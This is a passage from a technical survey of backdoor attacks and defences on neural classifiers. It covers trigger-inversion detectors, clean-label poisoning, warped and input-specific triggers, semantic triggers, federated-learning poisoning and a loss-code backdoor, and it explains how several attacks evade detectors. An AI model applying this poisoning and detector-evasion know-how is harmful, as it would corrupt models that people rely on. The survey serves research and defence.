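| Faces, 2,622 labels, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the last two, the search found a much smaller pattern that looked different and was in a different place, but still led to the target label. The most important neurons for the recovered and original triggers were also mostly different. In the model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining with the recovered trigger nevertheless disabled both backdoors, though for the watermark model retraining on clean images had the same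 effect.

### Where the search fails

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels that works on images of every class. If the first mask in the example above had size 55 instead of 14, its index would be about 1.4 and the defender would miss the backdoor. In the traffic sign model, detection failed when the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. The limit was 18% of the image for the digit model and 39% for the face model with 1,283 labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, because clean labels tend to need larger masks when a model has more labels.

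The outlier test also works only if most labels are clean. It became unreliable on the traffic sign model when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoor. The search still recovered a trigger for each of these labels, so a person who looked at the patterns might have noticed the backdoors. If several triggers lead to the same label, one run finds only one of them. With nine such triggers in the traffic sign model, three rounds of search and repair reduced the success rate of each to below 5%.

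Xiang and colleagues object most to the assumption that an attacker poisons images from every class. A trigger that looks natural in one class often looks odd in another, such as a bird in the sky added to an underwater scene, so a careful attacker might poison images from only one class. Wang and colleagues had anticipated these "partial" backdoors and suggested a separate search for each pair of original and target labels. This worked in a test on MNIST, but it multiplies the number of searches by the number of labels. For a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, one search per label already took 5.2 hours in total, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unlikely labels early.

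Xiang and colleagues also found that the search was sensitive to λ. On CIFAR-10, unless they chose λ carefully, the search returned either a small mask that changed too few labels or a sprawling pattern unrelated to the real trigger. In their own method, the defender fixes a small square window for each pair of classes, instead of searching for a mask, and measures the largest share of images that any pattern inside the window can push from one class to the other. A high share suggests a backdoor. This method doesn't assume that every class is affected, and it allows for large triggers because part of a large trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. But it still assumes that some small pattern of pixels can activate the backdoor.

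Neither method covers triggers that are not pixel patterns. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that existing searches miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Warped triggers and triggers that differ from image to image cause similar problems.

### Mixing images and exciting neurons

A defender can also test each input as it arrives. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) blend the incoming image with many randomly chosen clean images and check whether the predicted label stays the same. In their example, a network labels any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. The predictions varied when they blended an ordinary 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but were all 7 when they first added the square to the 8.

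STRIP measures how much the predictions vary across the blends by their entropy, which is zero if the network gives every blend the same label with certainty and grows as the predictions spread out. It flags an input as triggered if the entropy is below a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall. On CIFAR-10 and a traffic sign dataset, it could separate the two without rejecting any clean inputs or missing any triggered ones. STRIP needs only the model's outputs and a small set of clean images. It can also handle large triggers such as the Hello Kitty pattern, which Neural Cleanse struggles with.

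STRIP assumes that the trigger is universal and strong enough to survive blending. Gao, Xu and colleagues write that constant predictions "can only occur" if the model has a backdoor and the input carries the trigger. This is probably an overstatement, because a strong enough adversarial patch, like the toaster sticker, might well produce the same constant predictions in a network without a backdoor. Blocking such an input would still be useful, but it would be a mistake to conclude that someone had tampered with the model.

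Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) look for the backdoor in individual neurons, using a method they call *ABS* (artificial brain stimulation). They set one neuron at a time to different activation levels and record how the outputs change. If raising a neuron's activation strongly increases the score of one label whatever the input, they treat the neuron as suspect and search for an input pattern that excites it. They report detecting over 90% of backdoored models in most settings with only one clean image per label, and say that Neural Cleanse needs many images and small triggers to perform well. The *ABS* code repository also has a version adapted for the first four rounds of TrojAI, a competition for backdoor detectors.

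ABS allows the trigger to be large, but assumes that it acts through a neuron that can force a label largely by itself. Earlier results partly support this assumption. The BadNets traffic sign network had a few groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present, and Wang and colleagues found that the 1% of neurons most relevant to a backdoor were enough to make it work. But they had to switch off about 30% of one layer's neurons to disable the backdoor in their traffic sign model, so other neurons could produce the same effect. ABS may still work despite this redundancy, because it needs to find only one sufficient neuron, but it could miss a backdoor that depends on small contributions from many neurons.

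### The smallest adversarial patch

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, make a more basic criticism of trigger inversion. They argue that Neural Cleanse and similar methods try to detect a backdoor by searching for "the smallest adversarial patch", and that the papers proposing these methods never explain how the two are connected.

Wang and colleagues searched for a trigger by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to label t, which means maximising that probability over many images. Brown and colleagues did the same to make the toaster patch, but they chose the patch's shape in advance and averaged over many positions, while Wang and colleagues let the search choose the shape and penalised its size. Apart from how it handles shape and size, nothing in the search distinguishes a trigger that someone planted from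 a patch that happens to work.

Trigger inversion relies on defining a backdoor by its effect, which is to give many inputs the same wrong label. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor by its origin, as a pattern "trained into" the network, but their search doesn't test where a pattern came from. They distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples on the grounds that an adversarial change works on only one image. They cite universal perturbations and the adversarial patch, but set them aside because those attacks assume an uninfected model. A defender can't assume the model is either infected or uninfected, because that is what they are trying to find out.

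The search also returns a pattern for every label of every model, because a large enough patch can make any image classifier output any label. The method therefore detects backdoors only by comparing the sizes of the patterns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov think this relies on an unstated assumption that patches in clean models are large relative to the image and planted triggers are small. The results in *Neural Cleanse* fit this assumption, but the evidence is limited. The two models with 2,622 labels were backdoored versions of the same network, so the comparison included only five different clean models.

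In the face model with 1,283 labels, the test flagged the infected label but also 23 others that had no backdoor. Wang and colleagues reply that these labels are more vulnerable than the rest and that a user would want to know. This reasonably defends the test as a measure of vulnerability, but it also implies that a small mask doesn't prove tampering. False alarms on clean models later became a separate research problem.

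The definition by effect also leaves some backdoors out. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a backdoored model as one that supports a second task, chosen by the attacker, on inputs with a certain feature. The second task need not give every input the same label, and the feature may already be present in an ordinary input. A search for one small pattern that sends all images to one label will find such a backdoor only by luck. They consider the pixel-pattern backdoors that the search can find worse for the attacker than an adversarial patch, which has the same effect without requiring changes to the model, though they grant that a planted trigger can be much smaller.

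Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that if some triggers work like adversarial patches, defences against adversarial examples should also stop some backdoors, as do Tran and colleagues. If a model's label provably doesn't change under small perturbations up to a set limit, the model can't have a backdoor that responds to a perturbation within that limit. The guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that changes even one pixel by more than the limit.

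Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also showed that a model can pass Neural Cleanse while its backdoor still works, even if the attacker has only tampered with the loss code and the victim does the training. A large recovered mask therefore doesn't prove that a model is clean, and a small one doesn't prove that someone tampered with it.

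## 2018 to 2021: correct labels, warped images and triggers that vary by input

The attacks of 2017 had weaknesses that a defender could exploit. Most poisoned images had wrong labels, a person could often see the trigger, and the trigger was the same pattern of pixels in every image. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers designed attacks without these weaknesses.

### Why correct labels make poisoning harder

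Wrong labels are easy to find. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 poisoned images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the training set by loss. They found about 20 poisoned images with clearly wrong labels among the 300 images with the highest loss.

An attacker can avoid this through clean-label poisoning, which means stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels alone. The simplest form of this attack hardly works. Even when Tsipras and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class (1,250 images), the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. An attack that changed the labels needed only about 75 images.

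The small classifier with inputs x1, x2 and t shows why. Each training example changes the weight on t in proportion to (y - p)t. A correctly labelled "go" example with the trigger has t = 1 and y = 1, but a partly trained model can already predict the label from x1 and x2, so p might be 0.98 and the change proportional to only 0.02. If the attacker alters x1 and x2 so that p drops to 0.3, the change is proportional to 0.7, 35 times as large. The attacker therefore has to make the object harder for the network to recognise while the label still looks correct to a person.

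Tsipras and colleagues did this in two ways. One used a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. They found the lists that best reproduced an image from the target class and one from another class, then generated an image from numbers a fifth of the way from the first list to the second. The other method changed each image to raise a separately trained network's loss on the correct label, making it an adversarial example, and then added the trigger. They limited this change to the equivalent of shifting every colour value by about 5 units out of 255. The adversarial change only prepares the training images, and the attacker still chooses the trigger freely.

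The adversarial method worked better. With 75 poisoned images, it succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the target classes. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change unless the attacker poisoned the entire target class. In that case the network relied on the trigger alone and misclassified every clean image of the class.

Training on randomly flipped and cropped images, a common practice, made a trigger in one corner almost useless, so Tsipras and colleagues repeated it in all four corners. They also made it fainter, shifting pixels by only 16 units. This version needed about 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, using it at full strength at test time raised success to nearly 100%.

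They checked their explanation by measuring the training loss on poisoned images with the trigger removed. It stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify those images. Adding a little random noise to the poisoned images helped the attack, but heavy noise weakened it. They think this is probably because, when noise wipes out the object, even a weak response to the trigger gives the right label in training, and this response can't override a real object at test time.

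A clean-label attack can also keep the trigger out of the training data. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the hidden-trigger attack does this by slightly modifying images of the target class so that their internal features resemble those of images with the trigger.

### Signals and reflections

In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) left the objects unchanged and poisoned more of the target class. For handwritten digits, their trigger was a ramp that adds jΔ/m to every pixel in column j of an image with m columns, so the image gets gradually brighter from left to right, by at most Δ. With Δ = 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, a person barely notices this against the dark background, but a network detects it easily.

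With 20% of the target digit's images poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% when the target was 4 to 77% when it was 2. With 40% poisoned, the rate ranged from 69% to 91%, and a stronger ramp at test time raised it to at least 90% for all four digits tested. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 97%. Barni and colleagues note that attacks with changed labels need only about a tenth as much poisoned data.

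The ramp did not work on traffic signs, because it disappears in a textured image. The attack used a sine wave instead, Δ sin(2πjf/m), which produces f faint vertical bands. Average success rates ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest test signal and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. These averages overstate the attack's overall success, because they cover only the seven classes that were easiest to attack.

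The ramp worked on digits although the plain corner trigger failed on CIFAR-10, possibly because digits have a dark, empty background and photographs do not. A ramp across that background is probably easier to learn than the shape of a digit, so the network may come to rely on it before it can recognise the digit well.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used a trigger that people expect to see in photographs, the reflection in a pane of glass. They add a second picture x_R to the image x:

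x' = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here ⊗ is convolution, and k determines whether the reflection is a dimmed copy of the second picture, a blurred one, as if out of focus, or a doubled one, as in thick glass. Liu and colleagues selected 200 reflection pictures from 5,000 ordinary photographs. They repeatedly trained a network on poisoned data and kept the pictures that made the network assign the most validation images to the target label.

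They selected the pictures using one traffic sign dataset and then reused them on four other datasets. With 20% of the target class poisoned and all labels correct, the attack succeeded between 75% and 92% of the time. On German traffic signs, its success rate was 92%, compared with 78% for Tsipras and colleagues' attack and 73% for the sine wave. Retraining the last layer on clean data also weakened the reflections less. One pass cut the success rate of Tsipras and colleagues' attack to 20%, and four passes cut the sine wave's to 25%, while the reflections still succeeded more than 60% of the time after 15 passes.

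A natural trigger might set off the backdoor when the attacker doesn't intend it to. The network learns to respond to 200 varied reflections, so a reflection in an ordinary shop window might activate it.

### Warping the image

All of these triggers add something to the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead moves the existing pixels slightly, on the theory that people readily notice foreign content but are bad at noticing small distortions of shape.

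The attacker draws a coarse grid over the image, usually 4 by 4 points, gives each point a random shift, and scales the shifts to an average size of about half a pixel in each direction. Interpolating between the points gives a smooth shift for every pixel. Each pixel of the warped image takes its colour from the shifted position in the original. For example, if the shift at position (10, 10) is (0.5, -0.4), the new colour comes from position (10.5, 9.6), as a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. The attacker uses the same warp for every image, but its effect on the pixels depends on the picture, because the warp moves edges but leaves a plain blue sky unchanged.

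A network trained in the usual way on warped, relabelled images learned a backdoor based on pixel-level traces of the warping process rather than the warp itself. When Nguyen and Tran searched the network for its trigger with Neural Cleanse, they found a small scatter of points, and the pattern's unusually small size exposed the backdoor. They therefore also trained the network on correctly labelled images with other warps, which they made by adding random shifts to the attacker's warp. To fit this data, the network had to distinguish the attacker's warp from the others. In each round of training, 10% of images had the attacker's warp, 20% had another warp and the rest were clean.

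On four datasets, the attacker's warp triggered the backdoor at least 98.8% of the time. The networks classified images with other warps almost as accurately as clean ones. The backdoor also worked on 96% of 50 warped images photographed from a screen with a phone.

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could see the warp. They explained each attack to 40 participants, then showed them 25 clean traffic signs and 25 triggered versions and asked which were genuine.

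| Trigger | Triggered images judged genuine | Clean images judged triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Sine wave | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% |

The warp was much harder to spot than the other triggers, but the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong. Participants still identified about 61% of the warped signs, often because a circle was not quite round or an edge was slightly curved. They caught reflections almost every time, although Liu and colleagues had designed these to look natural. The test made every attack easier to detect than it would be in practice, since someone checking a real dataset would not know what to look for or expect half the images to be poisoned.

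WaNet evaded the detectors that Nguyen and Tran tried. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that acts as a trigger, but no small patch reproduces a warp, so it found nothing unusual. STRIP blends the input with other images, which destroys the warp, so the predictions varied as they would for a clean input. The spectral signature scores of clean and warped images overlapped completely.

### A different trigger for every image

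The year before, Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, had attacked the assumption that one trigger works on every image.

A small generator network g takes an image x and produces a trigger g(x) for that image alone. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together under two requirements.

The first requirement is that one image's trigger must not work on another image. In 10% of cases, training pairs an image with its own trigger and the target label. In another 10%, it pairs the image with a different image's trigger and the correct label. The second requirement is that the triggers must differ, which the attacker enforces by adding this term to the loss:

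‖x - x'‖ / ‖g(x) - g(x')‖

The term grows when two different images x and x' receive similar triggers. Both requirements were necessary. Without the mismatched pairs, a trigger made for one image worked on the others, and Neural Cleanse easily found the backdoor, with an anomaly index of 9.43. The generator gave every image the same trigger when the extra term was removed. The same input then appeared in training with both the correct label and the target label, and accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing.

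With both in place, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on all three datasets. When Nguyen and Tran gave an image a trigger made for a different image, the network still gave the correct label for 88% of CIFAR-10 images and 97% of traffic signs. Neural Cleanse found no unusually small pattern, because no single pattern activates the backdoor on all images. STRIP failed because blending changes the picture, so the trigger no longer matches it. However, the triggers are visible, and Nguyen and Tran concede that they look unnatural.

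This attack and WaNet both require control of the training process. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that only requires poisoning the data. It uses a technique from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in other content. An encoder network hides a short string in an image while changing its appearance as little as possible, and a decoder network learns to recover the string. The attacker runs some training images through the encoder and gives them the target label. The string is always the same, but the encoder hides it differently in each image, so the added noise varies.

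With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on the faces of 100 celebrities. With 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 95% of the time. The backdoor also survived pruning, a defence that removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. Removing 20% of the neurons in one layer cut the success rate of a blended trigger to below 10%, but the rate for Li and colleagues' attack stayed above 95%.

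Li and colleagues call a trigger "sample-specific" if it differs from image to image, even if it also works on other images. When they added the noise computed for one image to another, the attack's success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but only to 98.1% on faces. They suggest that the triggers were reusable on faces because faces resemble one another. The backdoor also worked on images of pure random noise that had passed through the encoder, so the network had probably learned some trace that the encoder leaves in any image.

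### The designs compared

| Trigger | Visible? | Fixed or varying | Labels changed? | Attacker controls | Assumption broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pattern on hard-to-learn images | faint in training | fixed | no | data | poisoned images have wrong labels |
| Ramp or sine wave | barely | fixed | no | data | poisoned images have wrong labels |
| Reflection | yes, but looks natural | drawn from 200 pictures | no | data | the trigger is one artificial pattern |
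| Warp | barely | fixed warp, varying pixel changes | yes | training | the trigger is added content |
| Input-aware pattern | yes | varies, mostly not reusable | yes | training | one trigger works on every image |
| Hidden string | barely | varies, sometimes reusable | yes | data | one trigger works on every image |

The clean-label attacks must poison a large share of the target class, and *NT-ML* (2025), which proposes a defence, still describes them as stealthier but less successful than attacks that change labels. The warp and the input-aware pattern evade more detectors, but only an attacker who trains the model can use them as designed.

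### How the attacks fare now

Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) uses BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack as its main benchmark for methods that repair backdoored models. Abbasi and colleagues conclude in a 2025 survey that many classical tools for filtering data and reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but work poorly against triggers that vary by input.

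WaNet's success depends more on the setting than the original results suggest. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested the attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after adapting the model to nine datasets. Its success rate was 80% to 99% on classes used in the adaptation and 44% to 98% on other classes. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), WaNet's success rate ranged from 17% to 88% across nine combinations of network and dataset.

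A trigger that is hard to see can still leave clear traces in the model's weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that defences examining the weights easily mitigated the stealthy attacks. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) found that WaNet changes images very little but is not uniformly hard to spot inside the model.

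Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found an even sharper contrast in vision transformers, which split an image into small squares and process them together. They looked for a class whose output weights line up unusually well with the weights of the early layers. This test needs no images and takes about a minute per model. It easily detected WaNet, was borderline for Li and colleagues' hidden strings, and missed patch triggers. This is probably because a network can detect a faint trigger spread over the whole image in each square separately, and so passes the signal on early. An attacker who controls training could probably evade the test.

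The same study suggests that triggers that change with the input vary less inside the network than in the image. Karayalçin and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between clean and triggered images to get one direction per model. Removing that direction from the weights cut the attack success rate to below 5% for every attack except a blended pattern on one dataset. A defender could not do this directly, because computing the direction requires knowing the trigger.

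### The same wrong label

Like a BadNets sticker, these triggers nearly always make the network give every triggered image the same wrong label. Nguyen and Tran also tested versions of both their attacks that make the network assign each image to the next class, as BadNets had done with digits.

In a smoothing test, heavy blurring reduced the input-aware network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95% to 35%. The single-label attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time, since the network did not need to recognise the object. The next-class attack does depend on recognising the object, so its success rate also fell to 35%.

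Fainter and more varied triggers also look more like adversarial examples. Nguyen and Tran present this as an advantage of the input-aware attack, because defenders will struggle to distinguish its triggers from the adversarial noise that affects all deep networks. The triggers still differ from adversarial noise because the attacker has trained the network to respond to the generator's changes.

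Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples make use of planted backdoors. They made small adversarial changes to clean images without aiming for a particular label. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the WaNet models gave the backdoor's target label to only about 2% to 4% of the changed images. Those images tended to shift the network's middle-layer activations in the same direction as the warp. The researchers found no such similarity for BadNets, probably because the changes were kept too small to reproduce a visible patch.

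## 2018 to 2021: semantic triggers and backdoors that switch the task

Most of the triggers described so far work only if someone alters the image or adds something to the scene. A semantic trigger is a meaningful feature that an ordinary input may already contain, such as a car's colour or a name in a film review, so the attacker may not have to change the input. From 2018 onwards, researchers demonstrated semantic triggers and built backdoors that make a model perform a different task instead of returning one fixed wrong label. Both resemble adversarial examples less than sticker triggers do.

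### Green cars and striped walls

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, attacked federated learning, in which participants keep their training data to themselves. In each round, a server sends the current model G to a random selection of participants. Each one trains it on private data to get a new model L, and the server averages the changes:

G_new = G + (η/n) Σ (L - G)

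Here n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate that the server sets. A participant who only trains on poisoned images achieves little, because averaging dilutes the update and later rounds erase it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore scale up the update. To make the shared model become X, the attacker submits G + (n/η)(X - G). Late in training, the honest participants' changes roughly cancel out, so averaging turns G into something close to X. In the experiments, n/η was 100.

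The image task was CIFAR-10, with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars "bird". The three triggers were features already present in some of the dataset's photographs: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a wall with vertical stripes behind the car (12). Only the attacker received these images. After a single attacker took part in one round, the model labelled nearly 100% of the test images with these features "bird", without losing accuracy on the main task. However, the 1,000 test images for each trigger were rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so this is weak evidence that the backdoor would work on green cars in general.

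The success rate then fell gradually as honest participants kept training. The striped wall worked better than green paint, perhaps because green cars look more like the honest participants' images. The same attack worked on a model that suggests the next word as a person types, where the attacker could, for example, make it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner than those with unusual ones.

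Bagdasaryan and colleagues use an example to show why an attacker might prefer a semantic backdoor to an adversarial example. They imagine someone who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards to turn them into adversarial examples. A semantic backdoor can use the unaltered advertisement as its trigger, and every car that runs the model will misread it.

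### Two familiar things in one picture

If an attacker uses one of a model's existing classes as a trigger, the model can no longer label that class correctly. For example, a model taught that umbrellas are traffic lights will mislabel ordinary umbrellas. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using a combination of familiar features as the trigger. Its face recognition model identifies persons A and B correctly on their own but names person C when A and B appear together. Any photographs of the two people will work, whereas a trigger made from one frontal picture of A might fail when A is in profile.

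Lin and colleagues made the poisoned examples by joining two images, for instance half an airplane and half a car. This leaves a visible seam, which a network readily learns as the trigger. When they did not correct for the seam, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, but ABS, a detector that stimulates single neurons, recovered a straight line that worked as a trigger on every image. They then added joined pairs from the same class with correct labels, so that the seam alone no longer predicted the attacker's label. The success rate fell to 80.8%, and ABS no longer detected the backdoor.

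| Task | Trigger | Attacker's label | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | airplane with car | bird | 82.7%, 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Traffic signs | two particular signs | a third sign | 94.5%, 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces | two particular people | a third person | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.3% |
| News topics | world news with sport | business | 89.7%, 88.5% | 89.2% |

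Lin and colleagues' object detection attacks come closest to using a trigger found in unaltered inputs. Everyday photo collections already contain people holding umbrellas overhead, so the researchers could train and test on natural images. The detector reported a traffic light in such scenes, with a score of 0.77 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. An umbrella that nobody was holding overhead did not trigger this detection.

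Neural Cleanse failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. Its anomaly index was 1.26 for the backdoored CIFAR-10 model and 1.37 for the clean one, both below the threshold of 2. Later detectors did better. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reports a method that correctly flagged "bird" as the infected label. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes building a scanner from examples of an attack, which raised detection accuracy on composite backdoors from 63% to 88%. The paper also classes the composite trigger as a kind of patch, because the attacker pastes one image onto another. This description fits the joined images but not the umbrella photographs.

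### Things people wear

In 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues tried real glasses as triggers with only five people and had mixed results. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven kinds of worn object, and used the 3,205 photographs to retrain three face recognition networks. The attacker mislabels photographs of people wearing the object but does not control training. The table gives the attack's success rates when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, and the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected.

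| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | Detected by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 10% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 0% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 0% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 30% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | not tested |

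Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible. This is true of VGG16 for every trigger except the earrings, but several triggers lowered the accuracy of the other two networks from about 100% to about 90%, which a developer might notice. The attack also requires poisoning roughly 15% to 25% of the training data, far more than Chen and colleagues needed with pasted-on sunglasses.

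Earrings failed as triggers because the networks rely on the middle of the face and hardly respond to anything at its edge. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, the rate fell from 99% to 81%.

They also tested weaker attackers. One could contribute images of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and poisoned a quarter of those images. Sunglasses still triggered the backdoor every time, but white tape did so only 68% of the time. Another attacker had no photographs of people wearing the trigger, so they pasted images of sunglasses or bandanas onto ordinary portraits. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated the resulting backdoors about as well as pasted ones.

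Three other detectors also did badly. Spectral signatures caught only about 40% of the poisoned images, and removing those images and retraining reduced the attack's success by less than two percentage points. Activation clustering wrongly flagged more than half of the clean images. Wenger and colleagues found that clean and triggered faces activated largely the same neurons, probably because a network trained on faces already has features for things like sunglasses. STRIP missed most triggered inputs because the trigger objects fade when it blends one image with another.

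Researchers still use worn objects as triggers. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to make people in the training photographs appear to wear black sunglasses, which looks more natural than pasting the sunglasses on. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) compared black masks and sunglasses with white ones in a federated system that classifies hair colour, and found that changing only the colour significantly affected the attack success rate. Colour would presumably not affect a network that had learned the general concept of sunglasses, so "semantic" describes how people see the trigger better than it describes what the network has learned.

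It is also debatable whether a worn object is a semantic trigger, as a green car is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called both semantic in 2018 because neither requires editing the digital image. By 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had put worn and placed objects in a separate "physical" category and reserved "semantic" for triggers that need no action by the attacker at test time.

### Why the trigger has to be rare

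If a trigger occurs in ordinary inputs, the backdoor conflicts with the main task, because the model can't give an input both its correct label and the attacker's. A bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark avoids this conflict. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that inputs with the trigger must make up only a small part of all inputs.

A backdoor that always works lowers accuracy on ordinary data by the share of inputs that contain the trigger, multiplied by the share of those inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's. Suppose one film review in 1,000 mentions a certain director and half of those reviews are negative. A backdoor that rates them all positive lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, too little for a tester to notice. If one review in five mentioned the director, the loss would be 10 points.

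This limits the main advantage of a semantic trigger. The attacker wants ordinary inputs to activate the backdoor, but each activation causes an error that someone might notice. A combination such as a person under an umbrella helps because it is much rarer than either of its parts. In federated learning, rarity also makes the backdoor last longer, because honest participants have few examples that would overwrite it.

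Wenger and colleagues measured clean accuracy on photographs in which nobody wore a trigger, so their figures for worn objects don't include accidental activations. Sunglasses are common, and in use, a model with the sunglasses backdoor would probably give the target's name to anyone who wore a similar pair, whether or not they knew about the attack.

### A backdoor as a second task

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat all of these attacks as one model learning two tasks. The main task m maps inputs X to labels Y. The backdoor task m* maps the inputs that contain the trigger, X*, to labels Y*. A model θ* is backdoored if

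θ*(x) = y for inputs without the trigger, and θ*(x*) = y* for inputs with it,

where y is the correct label and y* is whatever the attacker wants. Networks that learn several tasks usually have a separate set of outputs for each. A backdoored model has only one, so Y* must be a subset of Y.

Two functions specify the attack. The function μ turns an ordinary input into a triggered one, and ν(x, y) gives the attacker's label for an input x whose correct label is y. For a typical sticker attack, μ pastes the sticker and ν always returns the same label. For a semantic trigger, the attacker may use μ to make training examples, but at test time the input already contains the trigger. The definition also allows ν to return different labels for different inputs, as it does in experiments by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov.

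The attacker changes only the code that computes the loss, and never sees the training data or the finished model. During the victim's training, this code adds the trigger to copies of the current examples, computes a second loss on them and returns a weighted sum of the two losses. The attacker can't watch the training and tune the weights by hand, so the code calculates them. It picks non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the two gradients as short as possible, which keeps the larger gradient from dominating. For example, if the gradients are at right angles, with length 1 for the main task and 3 for the backdoor, the weights are 0.9 for the main task and 0.1 for the backdoor.

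| Main task | Trigger | Backdoor task | Main accuracy, clean and backdoored model | Backdoor accuracy, clean and backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | nine-pixel pattern | answer "hen" | 69.1%, 69.1% | 0%, 99% |
| ImageNet photographs | one pixel | answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| ImageNet photographs | a toy robot in the scene | answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
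| Two-digit numbers | a pattern in the corner | add the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 10%, 95% |
| Two-digit numbers | another pattern in the corner | multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Counting faces | one pixel switched off | identify four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Film reviews | the name Ed Wood | answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

The ImageNet attacks return one fixed label, as most earlier backdoors did, but on a harder dataset with 1,000 classes. The number reader's backdoor instead switches the task. The model normally reads an image of 73 as 73, but with one pattern in the corner it outputs 10, the sum of the digits, and with the other it outputs 21, the product. A clean model outputs the correct sum for 10% of images by coincidence, because a number such as 07 equals the sum of its digits.

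The face counter is meant for tasks such as measuring how full a room is, and it has five possible outputs: 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more. When a particular pixel is switched off, the same outputs indicate which of four chosen people is in the picture, or that none of them is. The accuracy of 62% is far below the other results, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider it high for a network not designed to identify people and for data in which the four rarely appear. To train this backdoor, the malicious code must identify who is in each training photograph, either by reading the image's metadata or by running its own face classifier.

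In the film review attack, the code replaced a random part of a training review with "Ed Wood" and labelled the result positive. Few test reviews mention the director, so the 98% presumably comes mainly from reviews into which the researchers inserted his name. They give only a couple of examples of the backdoor working on unaltered text. In one, the backdoored model rates a scathing review as positive after its writer remarks that even Ed Wood would have made a better film.

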